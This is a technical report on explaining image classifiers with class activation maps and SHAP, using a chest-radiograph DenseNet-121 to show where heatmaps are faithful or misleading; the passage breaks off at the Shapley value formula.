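# SHAP and class activation maps for explaining image classifiers

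## What a post-hoc explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns labels, usually with a probability for each. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose output depends on millions of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can tell from those weights why the network produced a particular label. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, made afterwards without changing the model. Most post-hoc explanations of image classifiers come from two families of methods. Class activation maps use the activity inside the network, while SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the changes in the network's output when parts of the image are removed. Both usually produce a coloured overlay that marks some parts of the image as more important than others.

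The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model designed to be understandable from the start. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes one such design, the concept bottleneck model, which must first predict concepts that people have named, such as an enlarged heart, and then derive the label from them. In its original form, it needs expensive hand-labelled concepts and can lose accuracy. Post-hoc methods avoid both problems because they work on a network that already exists, but they don't guarantee that the explanation matches what the network computed.

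### A classifier for chest radiographs

The example throughout this report is a network trained to classify chest radiographs. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations. Twelve are abnormalities such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart); the other two are "support devices" and "no finding". A rule-based program extracted the labels from the radiologists' written reports. The network is therefore trained with labels that indicate an effusion but not its location. DenseNet-121, which took images of 320 by 320 pixels, performed best of the four architectures tried. *CheXpert* averaged the outputs of many saved copies of the network, but one copy is enough to follow the steps in this report.

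The classifier receives the radiograph as a grid of 102,400 brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small square of weights, across the grid. At each position it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so a high sum means the spot resembles the pattern in the filter. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, and pooling layers shrink the grids by replacing neighbouring cells with their average or maximum.

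*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet-121, which has four blocks of layers. Each layer in a block receives the feature maps of all the layers before it and adds 32 of its own. Between blocks, a transition halves the number of maps and the height and width of each map.

| Stage | Grid | Feature maps at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 160 × 160 | 64 |
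| Pooling | 80 × 80 | 64 |
| Block 1 (6 layers) | 80 × 80 | 256 |
| Transition | 40 × 40 | 128 |
| Block 2 (12 layers) | 40 × 40 | 512 |
| Transition | 20 × 20 | 256 |
| Block 3 (24 layers) | 20 × 20 | 1,024 |
| Transition | 10 × 10 | 512 |
| Block 4 (16 layers) | 10 × 10 | 1,024 |

The network ends with 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, but its value depends on a much wider area because filters at every stage combine values from neighbouring cells.

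Global average pooling then replaces each feature map by its mean, which leaves 1,024 numbers, m₁ to m₁₀₂₄. For each of the 14 labels the last layer holds 1,024 weights and a constant b, and computes

s = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄m₁₀₂₄ + b.

This s is the class score, or logit. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained *CheXNet*, an earlier DenseNet-121 for chest radiographs, and converted each of its 14 scores to a probability separately with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This suits a patient who may have several findings at once. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Irvin and colleagues print a radiograph showing pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Their model gave this finding a probability of 0.824, which corresponds to a score of about 1.54 under the sigmoid.

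Averaging discards position. A strong response in the top left cell of a feature map adds the same amount to the score as an equally strong one in the bottom right cell. The effusion score is a single number that doesn't show where the responses occurred, but the feature maps one step earlier do.

### Gradients, attributions and heatmaps

The gradient of the effusion score with respect to a pixel is the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel's brightness, in the limit of tiny changes. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 102,400 gradients in one backward pass. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew the absolute values of these gradients as a picture. They reasoned that, close to the given image, the score is almost a linear function of the pixels, with the gradients as its coefficients.

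That holds only for small changes, and removing a whole effusion is a large one. A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in this image, which does not show everything the score depends on. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, overstates what the calculation supports when it describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the score rather than the probability because their network's class probabilities had to sum to 1, so one class's probability could rise merely because another's fell. This problem doesn't arise with 14 separate sigmoids. The gradient of the probability p is then the gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p), which gives the same picture, only fainter when the network is nearly certain.

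An attribution is a number given to a part of the image for its contribution to the model's output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defines a local attribution as a vector with one number for each feature the model uses. For an image, a feature may be a pixel, a cell of the 10 by 10 grid or a superpixel, which is a patch of neighbouring pixels that the method treats as one. A heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map, shows the attributions as colours over the image.

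Drawing the map involves further choices. *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) enlarges its map to the size of the radiograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with blended values, and lays it over the image in colour at 0.45 opacity. The interpolation produces the smooth contours that seem to trace an organ. In the running example, the same treatment would turn 100 numbers into 102,400 coloured pixels.

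The map's coarseness depends on the pooling. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) removed the last block and the transition before it from a DenseNet-121 and retrained the rest on CheXpert. The class activation maps became finer, and classification performance did not fall significantly. The team also multiplied each map by the predicted probability, so that maps for confident predictions look brighter. Two teams that scale their maps differently could therefore publish quite different images from much the same attributions.

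All these maps are local explanations. Each concerns one prediction for one image, so a heatmap for one patient's radiograph supports no conclusion about the next patient's. A global explanation describes what a model relies on across a dataset or a class. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds. For the global one, they started from a blank image and changed its pixels step by step to raise the score of a class, with a penalty on extreme values. The result was a synthetic image showing, in effect, what the network had learned to associate with the class.

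### What the two families measure

A class activation map redistributes activity already inside the network. The effusion score is a weighted sum of averages over 100 cells, plus a constant. Calculating the weighted sum cell by cell gives each cell's share of the score, apart from the constant. The network runs once, on the original image, without testing how the score would change if the image were different. Grad-CAM, the best-known variant, takes its weights from gradients of the class score, which extends the method to networks with a different final stage.

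SHAP compares the classifier's outputs when different parts of the image are shown or hidden. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from a base value, which is the expected output when nothing about the image is known, and reveal the features one at a time until the output reaches its actual value. Each feature gets credit for the change it brings, but that credit depends on the order. If there is fluid on both sides of the chest and either side alone would produce a high effusion score, the side revealed first gets nearly all the credit. A SHAP value is therefore the feature's average effect over all possible orders.

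Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of additive attributions satisfies three conditions they consider desirable, and much of SHAP's reputation is due to that theorem. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a rule for the model's output when some features are missing. An image classifier always needs a full grid of pixels, so someone has to choose what replaces a hidden region, such as a lung in an X-ray, and the attributions depend on that choice.

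SHAP and class activation maps have separate origins. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1951 and published in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's gains among its members. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, bringing six existing explanation methods under one definition. They credit three earlier methods with applying Shapley's idea to model predictions. Class activation maps came out of computer vision. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the original method, now known as CAM, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) generalised it in *Grad-CAM*.

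### Faithful and plausible explanations

The central distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is between an explanation being faithful, meaning it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and being plausible, meaning it convinces people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

Radiographers often place a small metal letter at the edge of the image to record the patient's left or right side. If one ward uses a distinctive marker and most of its patients have effusions, a network could learn to raise the effusion score whenever that marker is present. The marker would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the network is meant to recognise. A heatmap for one of these patients could still be centred on the lower lung, and a radiologist would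 approve of it. But if erasing the marker would sharply lower the score and erasing the fluid would hardly change it, the map is plausible but unfaithful. The architecture allows this because a cell over the lung can carry information that entered at the edge of the image. Conversely, a map that highlights the metal letter looks absurd but may be faithful to the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They object to human-made reference answers for a similar reason. These record what a model should have used, but a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a correct one does. By this standard, the early evidence for heatmaps in radiology was weak. Rajpurkar and colleagues printed six radiographs with class activation maps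 and a radiologist's captions, which say that the model correctly found the masses, the fluid or the enlarged heart. This agreement with a radiologist is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful. The early evidence for SHAP had a related weakness. Lundberg and Lee supported their methods partly with user studies of agreement with human intuition, and Jacovi and Goldberg list their paper among those that do not clearly separate plausibility from faithfulness.

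An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning. They also think that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. There is still no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary between models or tasks.

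### What developers and physicians ask

A developer wants to know whether the model uses the right evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that, for models still weaker than people, explanations should expose failures and so direct further research. Because the question is about the model, the developer needs a faithful map to answer it. A map that is merely plausible does harm because it hides the fault the developer is looking for.

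A physician wants to know whether a finding is real and where it is in the patient, but a heatmap gives only indirect evidence of either. The map comes from the same network as the probability, so it is not a second opinion. If the effusion score is wrong, even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the wrong score came from. The network also computes all 14 scores for every radiograph, so software can draw an effusion map for a patient without an effusion. Test results are a better guide to whether a finding is real. On 500 studies that radiologists had labelled, Irvin and colleagues measured an AUROC (the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one) of 0.97 for pleural effusion and 0.85 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

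Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the network responded, not what it recognised there or why it chose the class. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. Grad-CAM finds the cat in a photograph, but the coarse map does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over other cats. Nguyen and colleagues criticise saliency maps in general for the same reason, since the maps cannot separate a response to a bird's beak from a response to a bright area. One of the six radiographs in *CheXNet* shows why this matters. The patient has a collapsed right lung and a chest tube, and according to the caption, the model detects the abnormal lung. A chest tube is a standard treatment for a collapsed lung and usually lies on the same side. A highlighted area there is equally consistent with a network that has learned to recognise collapsed lungs and one that has learned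 to recognise tubes, which would miss patients who have not yet been treated.

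## How to compute a class activation map, and when it marks regions the model ignored

A class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, taken before pooling discards their spatial information. Methods differ mainly in how they set the weights, and some can highlight a region that has no effect on the class score.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

The procedure is much the same for every method:

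1. Choose a class, such as pleural effusion, and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Run the image through the network and keep that layer's feature maps. For the radiograph classifier these are 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells.
3. Find a weight for each feature map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Set negative sums to zero.
6. Rescale the grid so that its values run from 0 to 1.
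7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

The original CAM takes its weights directly from the network's last layer. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and let wₖ be the weight that the last layer gives to the mean of that map when it computes the class score. The map is then

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j).

Zhou and colleagues did not include step 5 in this definition, so their map can contain negative values. They also needed a network in which the pooled means feed straight into the output layer, so they had to rebuild AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, three standard classifiers of the time. They replaced the later layers of each with a new convolutional layer, a pooling layer and an output layer, then trained the result further on 1.3 million photographs. These changes raised VGGnet's error rate from 31.2% to 33.4%.

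Grad-CAM works without rebuilding the network. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the gradient of the class score s with respect to every cell of every feature map, and use the average gradient over a map's N cells as its weight:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)).

This takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. The score only has to be differentiable with respect to the feature maps, so the network can end in several fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input.

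### Why CAM and Grad-CAM agree on a pooling network

The two methods give the same picture for any network that ends, like DenseNet-121, in global average pooling and a single output layer. The class score of such a network is

s = Σₖ wₖmₖ + b, where mₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

Raising one cell of map k by a small amount raises the mean mₖ by 1/N of that amount and changes the score by wₖ/N times that amount. The gradient is therefore wₖ/N in every cell, so its average αₖ is also wₖ/N. This makes Grad-CAM before step 5 equal to M divided by N, where N is 100 for the radiograph classifier. Rescaling the grid in step 6 removes the factor of 1/N.

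Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked this on a DenseNet-121 with the same 10 by 10 grid and 14 scores. On eight radiographs, 100 times the Grad-CAM values matched the CAM values to within 0.000016, where the highest value in a map was 31.25. So explaining this network doesn't require gradients. One forward pass provides the feature maps, and the 14 rows of weights in the last layer turn them into 14 heatmaps. The proof requires the feature maps exactly as they enter the pooling layer, so software that reads them before some further operation will produce a different map.

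The full map, with its negative values, also has a fixed total. Adding up M over all cells gives

Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = N Σₖ wₖmₖ = N(s − b).

The map's cells sum to N(S − b), where N is the number of cells, S is the class score and b is the class's bias. Zhou and colleagues wrote the identity without N or b because they pooled by adding rather than averaging and fixed the bias at zero. Because of this identity, Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a rearrangement of the score over the image. The map adds the location of the evidence. No cell includes the bias, so every cell can be positive while the class score is negative, if b is low enough.

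### A worked example, and what dropping negatives hides

Take a network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]],

with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The first map responds in the top left to something that counts for the class, and the second responds in the bottom right to something that counts against it. Their means are 1 and 0.5, so s − b = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. CAM gives

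M = [[4, 0], [0, −2]],

which sums to 2, or 4 × 0.5, as the identity requires. The gradients are 1/4 throughout the first map and −1/4 throughout the second. Grad-CAM is therefore [[1, 0], [0, −0.5]] before step 5 and [[1, 0], [0, 0]] after it.

The finished heatmap shows one bright corner and no sign of the evidence against the class. If the response in A₂ were 6 instead of 2, M would be [[4, 0], [0, −6]], with a sum of −2, and s − b would fall to −0.5. With a bias of zero, the sigmoid would give a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.62. The heatmap would be identical even though the label would change at a threshold of one half.

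Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because these cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, such as a dog when the class is "cat". When they located objects in ImageNet photographs by drawing boxes around the highlighted regions, the error rate was 59.65% with this step and 74.98% without it. Dropping negative values makes sense for outlining the cat, but less sense for a radiograph classifier with 14 separate sigmoids. Such a classifier scores effusion separately from cardiomegaly, and a negative cell may contain, for instance, a sharp lower corner of the lung that fluid would have blurred. A developer who wants to know why the effusion score is low needs those cells. Drawing the signed map in two colours shows them without extra computation and preserves the sum identity.

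### When averaging the gradients goes wrong

Averaging the gradients within a feature map loses no information in a network with global average pooling, because those gradients are all equal. Many other networks end in a layer that gives each position its own weight, so the average mixes weights from different positions.

The smallest example of Grad-CAM marking an ignored region has one feature map with two cells. The activations are (2, 2), the weights are (1, 0), and there is no bias. The score is 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2, so the second cell has no effect on it. The gradients equal the weights, (1, 0), and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 0.5 and returns (1, 1), which assigns half of the total to the ignored cell. If the second activation rose from 2 to 200, the score would still be 2, but Grad-CAM would return (1, 100), with its peak on the ignored cell.

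Grad-CAM can also get the sign wrong. With weights of (3, −1) and the same activations, the average weight is 1 and Grad-CAM returns (2, 2), although the second cell lowers the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes the general problem. A single weight can rescale a feature map or flip its signs, but the relative sizes of its cells stay the same however the later layers use them.

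Their remedy, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell and then adds up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ [∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)] Aₖ(i, j).

Multiplying activations (2, 2) by weights (1, 0) cell by cell gives (2, 0), and multiplying them by weights (3, −1) gives (6, −2). In both cases the cells add up to the score.

If the last convolutional layer feeds one fully connected layer, the class score s is the sum of wₖ(i, j)Aₖ(i, j) over all maps and cells, plus b. The gradient of s with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is the weight wₖ(i, j), so the HiResCAM value H(i, j) is exactly the part of the sum that comes from position (i, j), and the whole map adds up to s − b. Draelos and Carin use this to guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only locations that raise the class score, provided that the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from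 the last convolutional layer. HiResCAM can still be computed with several fully connected layers or at an earlier layer, but the proof doesn't cover those cases. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every network.

A pooling network meets both conditions, with equal weights across each map, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. Replacing Grad-CAM, as advised, therefore makes no difference for a standard DenseNet, ResNet or GoogLeNet explained at its last convolutional layer. To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34 without the pooling. They trained these on PASCAL VOC 2012, which contains photographs of 20 kinds of object, and measured how far each heatmap was from the locations the network had used. Grad-CAM's average distance was above zero for every class. HiResCAM's was exactly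 zero, but this follows from the proof, since they defined the true locations by the same calculation.

In a more informative test, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 pairs of an image and a class, with five workers answering each question. In 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%. Grad-CAM's highlights were also bigger and rounder for most classes. Its maps looked more plausible even though they were less faithful to the model, so a developer choosing by eye would have chosen the wrong method.

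Draelos and Carin also show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A developer who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have wrongly concluded that the network had learned a shortcut. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Other ways to set the weights

Several later methods keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. The table lists the extra computation each method needs after the first forward pass.

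| Method | Weight | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | Weight in the output layer | None, but the network must end in pooling and one output layer |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient over the map | One backward pass |
| HiResCAM | Gradient in each cell | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | One backward pass |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient in each cell | One backward pass |
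| Score-CAM | Class score after the map has masked the image | One full forward pass per feature map |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score without the map | One pass through the later layers per feature map |

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, sought a heatmap that shows every object when a photograph contains several of the same class. They argue that a plain average of the gradients favours patterns that cover a large area. In their illustration, three feature maps of 80 cells respond to parts of the object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. With a gradient of 1 in each responding cell, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts appear faint in the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ multiplies each positive gradient by a coefficient, derived from second and third derivatives, that is meant to even out these differences.

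The coefficients in Grad-CAM++ usually have very little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, calculated them for 10,000 photographs and found that they are nearly always close to one half. Rescaling the map cancels this common factor, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. The exceptions can do harm, because a coefficient becomes extremely large when the denominator of its formula is close to zero. The extremes in their sample were about −1.4 million and 560,000. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations.

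Grad-CAM++ removes negative gradients, which changes the map even for a pooling network. A feature map with a negative weight in the output layer has negative gradients everywhere, so Grad-CAM++ leaves it out of the sum. CAM keeps it, so evidence for and against the class can cancel within a cell. Suppose that in one cell A₁ is 4 and A₂ is 6, with weights of 1 and −1 as before. CAM gives 4 − 6 = −2, and the cell stays dark. Grad-CAM++ counts only A₁, so the cell lights up even though its net effect is to lower the score.

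LayerCAM shares this feature. Its formula, given in *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), is the HiResCAM formula with every negative gradient set to zero. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed the method to use earlier layers, which have finer grids, and they combine maps from several layers into one.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes weights without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the regions where the map responds stay visible. It then runs the network on each masked image and subtracts the class score of a baseline image from the result. A softmax converts these differences into positive weights that sum to 1. For the radiograph classifier, this takes 1,024 additional runs of the network for one finding in one patient.

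They object to gradients for two reasons. Gradients can vanish where a network's response is saturated, and the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight isn't always the one that raises the score most when used to mask the image. Neither objection matters much for a pooling network. The gradients at its last layer are the constants wₖ/N, so saturation cannot make them vanish. And each feature map contributes its weight times its activation to the heatmap, so a large weight on a weak response adds little.

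Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, a version of VGGnet that ends in several fully connected layers. When they blanked half of the pixels according to each heatmap, the class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM, 45.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The gap is large, but Score-CAM chooses its weights by masking images and measuring the score, which is nearly what the test does. Score-CAM's softmax also makes every weight positive, so its heatmap cannot show evidence against the class when the feature maps contain no negative values.

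Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures the effect on the score. Only the layers after that map have to run again, so it takes less compute than Score-CAM when the map comes from the last convolutional layer. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) gives the weight of map k as (s − sₖ)/s, where s is the original score and sₖ is the score without map k.

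Dividing by s reverses the signs of the weights when s is negative, as it is when the network predicts that a finding is absent. In the 2 by 2 example with a bias of −1, the score is −0.5. Without A₁ it would be −1.5, so A₁ supports the class, but its weight is (−0.5 + 1.5)/(−0.5) = −2. The weight of A₂ is +1. After step 5 the heatmap highlights only the bottom right corner, which holds the evidence against the class. This seldom matters in ImageNet work, because people usually explain the winning class and its score is positive, but a radiograph classifier has negative scores for most findings in most patients.

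### A network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested whether the problem with averaging persists in a realistic network. They modified VGG16 so that one region of the image could not affect the output. Any highlight there would therefore be an error, whatever the network had learned.

First they removed the last pooling layer, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The next layer is fully connected and has a separate weight for every cell. They set its weights for the bottom nine rows to zero and kept them at zero throughout training. The cells in the top five rows also take in pixels from further down the image, so the team traced the connections back through the convolutions. They found that only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output.

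With the mask, the network's first guess was still right for 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, against 71.5% for the same network without the mask. Objects in ImageNet tend to be in the middle of the picture, so the network could classify most photographs without the bottom quarter.

Each test image had an animal in the blind zone and another of the same kind above it. For the first set, the team made one composite for each of 100 animal classes, with the top 170 rows from one validation photograph and the bottom 54 from another, which left a visible seam. For the second set, the team generated 100 images of the same classes with the image generator DALL·E 3. They prompted it for one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the images so that the lower animal fell mostly in the blind zone.

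Each heatmap's score is the strength inside the blind zone divided by the strength of the whole map. Strength is the square root of the sum of the squared values, so a score of 22.7% does not mean that 22.7% of the colour lies in the blind zone. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49%, because the blind zone covers about 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

| Method | Composites (%) | Generated images (%) |
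|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

XGrad-CAM averages the gradients, giving more weight to active cells. Opti-CAM searches for weights that keep the score high when the heatmap masks the image. Eigen-CAM uses the dominant pattern in the feature maps, regardless of the class, and performs slightly worse than a uniform map.

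Every method except HiResCAM applies one weight to a whole feature map. The convolutional layers respond alike to both animals, so a weight that is high because of the upper animal also highlights the lower one. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure the network's actual response instead of using gradients, but they also reduce it to one number per map and do only slightly better than Grad-CAM.

The paper also has a theorem about a simpler network with one convolutional layer, random weights and an output layer cut off from the lower half of the image. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. With random weights, the sum in a given cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and step 5 removes the negative cases, so the average has to be positive. The theorem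 also doesn't describe how training changes the map.

The team designed the experiment to provoke the error by putting an animal in the blind zone, which guaranteed a strong response there. Trained networks seldom have a region with weights of exactly zero, and the percentages don't measure how often Grad-CAM misleads in ordinary use. They do show that it can mislead in an accurate network without any visible sign in the picture. A network that pools its last feature maps, like the radiograph classifier, cannot have this fault at its last layer, because it weights all the cells of a map equally.

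HiResCAM scored a perfect zero because the gradient is zero in the nine masked rows. Any method that multiplies each cell by its own gradient would also score zero, including, by its formula, LayerCAM, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues left for later work. The guarantee of Draelos and Carin doesn't explain HiResCAM's score, because it doesn't apply to the masked network, which has three fully connected layers.

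The same zeros can also make a heatmap miss pixels that affect the score. HiResCAM's heatmap is blank over the bottom 136 pixel rows, or 61% of the image, but only the bottom 54 rows cannot affect the score. Pixels in the other 82 rows, which make up more than a third of the image, can change the score even though HiResCAM never marks them.

### Cells are not patches of the image

The team could see both faults in the blind-zone experiment because they knew which pixels could affect the output. In ordinary use nobody knows this, and people read each cell of the map as if it represented the patch of the image beneath it. Zhou and colleagues justified enlarging the map with the intuition that each feature map responds to a pattern within its receptive field. But a cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, is much larger than that patch.

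In the masked VGG16, for example, the 14 by 14 grid divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16. The top five rows of cells cover the top 80 pixel rows, but pixels as far down as row 170 affect them. That is 90 pixels, or more than five cells, below the area the cells cover.

In DenseNet-121, every cell of the final feature maps can depend on every pixel of the radiograph. Each of the 16 layers in the last block applies a filter of 3 by 3 cells, which brings in information from one cell further away in every direction. Nine such layers can carry information between opposite corners of a 10 by 10 grid. Nearby pixels may well matter most in practice, but the architecture doesn't require them to.

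The proofs about CAM and HiResCAM show exactly how much each cell contributes to the score, but not which pixels produced the cell's value. Even a correctly computed map can therefore highlight the lung when a metal letter at the edge of the radiograph produced the values in those cells.

### Which layer to use

Class activation maps are usually computed from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this layer to offer the best compromise between detecting meaningful patterns and keeping their positions, since later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, but fully connected layers lose the positions. They also found that Grad-CAM was worse at telling classes apart at earlier layers.

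A class activation map has a coarse grid. Ten cells across a chest radiograph are too few to trace the edge of an effusion, and a small nodule may take up a fraction of one cell. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the grid when they rebuilt GoogLeNet, removing several layers to change its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. Boxes drawn from the maps were wrong for 60.1% of photographs with the original network and 56.4% with the rebuilt one, counting wrong labels as errors. The boxes improved even though the network's classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

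The alternative is to keep the network unchanged and take the map from an earlier layer. In DenseNet-121, the third block outputs a 20 by 20 grid. This finer map is easier to read, but a transition and another 16 layers lie between the block and the score, so the gradients differ from cell to cell and from image to image. As a result, CAM and Grad-CAM are no longer equal, and neither the sum identity nor HiResCAM's guarantee holds.

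Sources disagree on which variants work at earlier layers. Wang and colleagues say that Score-CAM can use any convolutional layer. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) says that Score-CAM and most other methods with one weight per feature map fail at shallow layers, but that LayerCAM works there. The second view fits the arithmetic better, because an early feature map responds to something simple, such as an edge, wherever it occurs in the image. Picking out the edges that mattered requires a separate weight for each cell, as in LayerCAM, rather than a single weight for the whole map.

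### Rescaling and enlargement

Step 6 discards the strength of the evidence. Most software divides each map by its own maximum, so the brightest cell gets the same red in every image. If two radiographs have effusion maps with the same shape and no negative cells, their heatmaps look identical even when one map sums to 150 and the other to 15. By the sum identity, s − b is 1.5 for the first and 0.15 for the second. With a bias of −1, the scores are 0.5 and −0.85, and the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.30.

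The same happens between findings in one patient. Software that draws all 14 maps will give each a red centre, even for findings to which the network gave a very low probability. Boxes drawn from a heatmap have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues outlined the region above 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. Because these thresholds are relative to the maximum, they produce a box around any map with a positive cell, however small its value.

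A fixed colour scale avoids this. A developer can compute the unscaled maps for a few hundred radiographs, choose one maximum for each finding and use it for every patient, so that weak evidence looks weak. Printing the probability beside the map also helps, but the reader still has to correct for the colours. Rescaling does not move a map's peak, so it does not affect measurements that depend only on the peak's location.

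Some programs also subtract the smallest value before they divide. If every cell is positive, which can happen when the evidence is spread across the whole chest, the weakest positive cell then appears as zero. If no cell is positive, step 5 leaves a grid of zeros, and the program can't divide by a maximum of zero. The software should then report that the map is empty, because stretching tiny rounding errors to full colour would highlight regions that contain no positive evidence.

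Enlarging the map adds no information, but it moves the edges. In the blind-zone experiment, the nine masked rows make up 64% of the grid, but HiResCAM's blank area was 61% of the enlarged map because interpolation had spread the last active row half a cell downwards. On a 10 by 10 grid over a radiograph 320 pixels wide, half a cell is 16 pixels, or 5% of the width, so interpolation alone can shift a contour by that much. Showing the cells as plain squares looks cruder but shows the true resolution clearly.

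## How to compute SHAP values for an image

SHAP treats the regions of an image as players in a game and the classifier's output as the amount they earn together. Computing the values requires running the classifier many times with different regions visible. With more than about twenty regions, there are too many combinations to try, so nearly every SHAP heatmap is an estimate. Estimation methods differ in what access to the network they need and what errors they make.

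### The Shapley value

Let n be the number of regions and S any set of them. Write v(S) for the classifier's output when only the regions in S are visible and replacement pixels fill the rest. The next section covers the choice of those pixels. The SHAP value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of regions in S.

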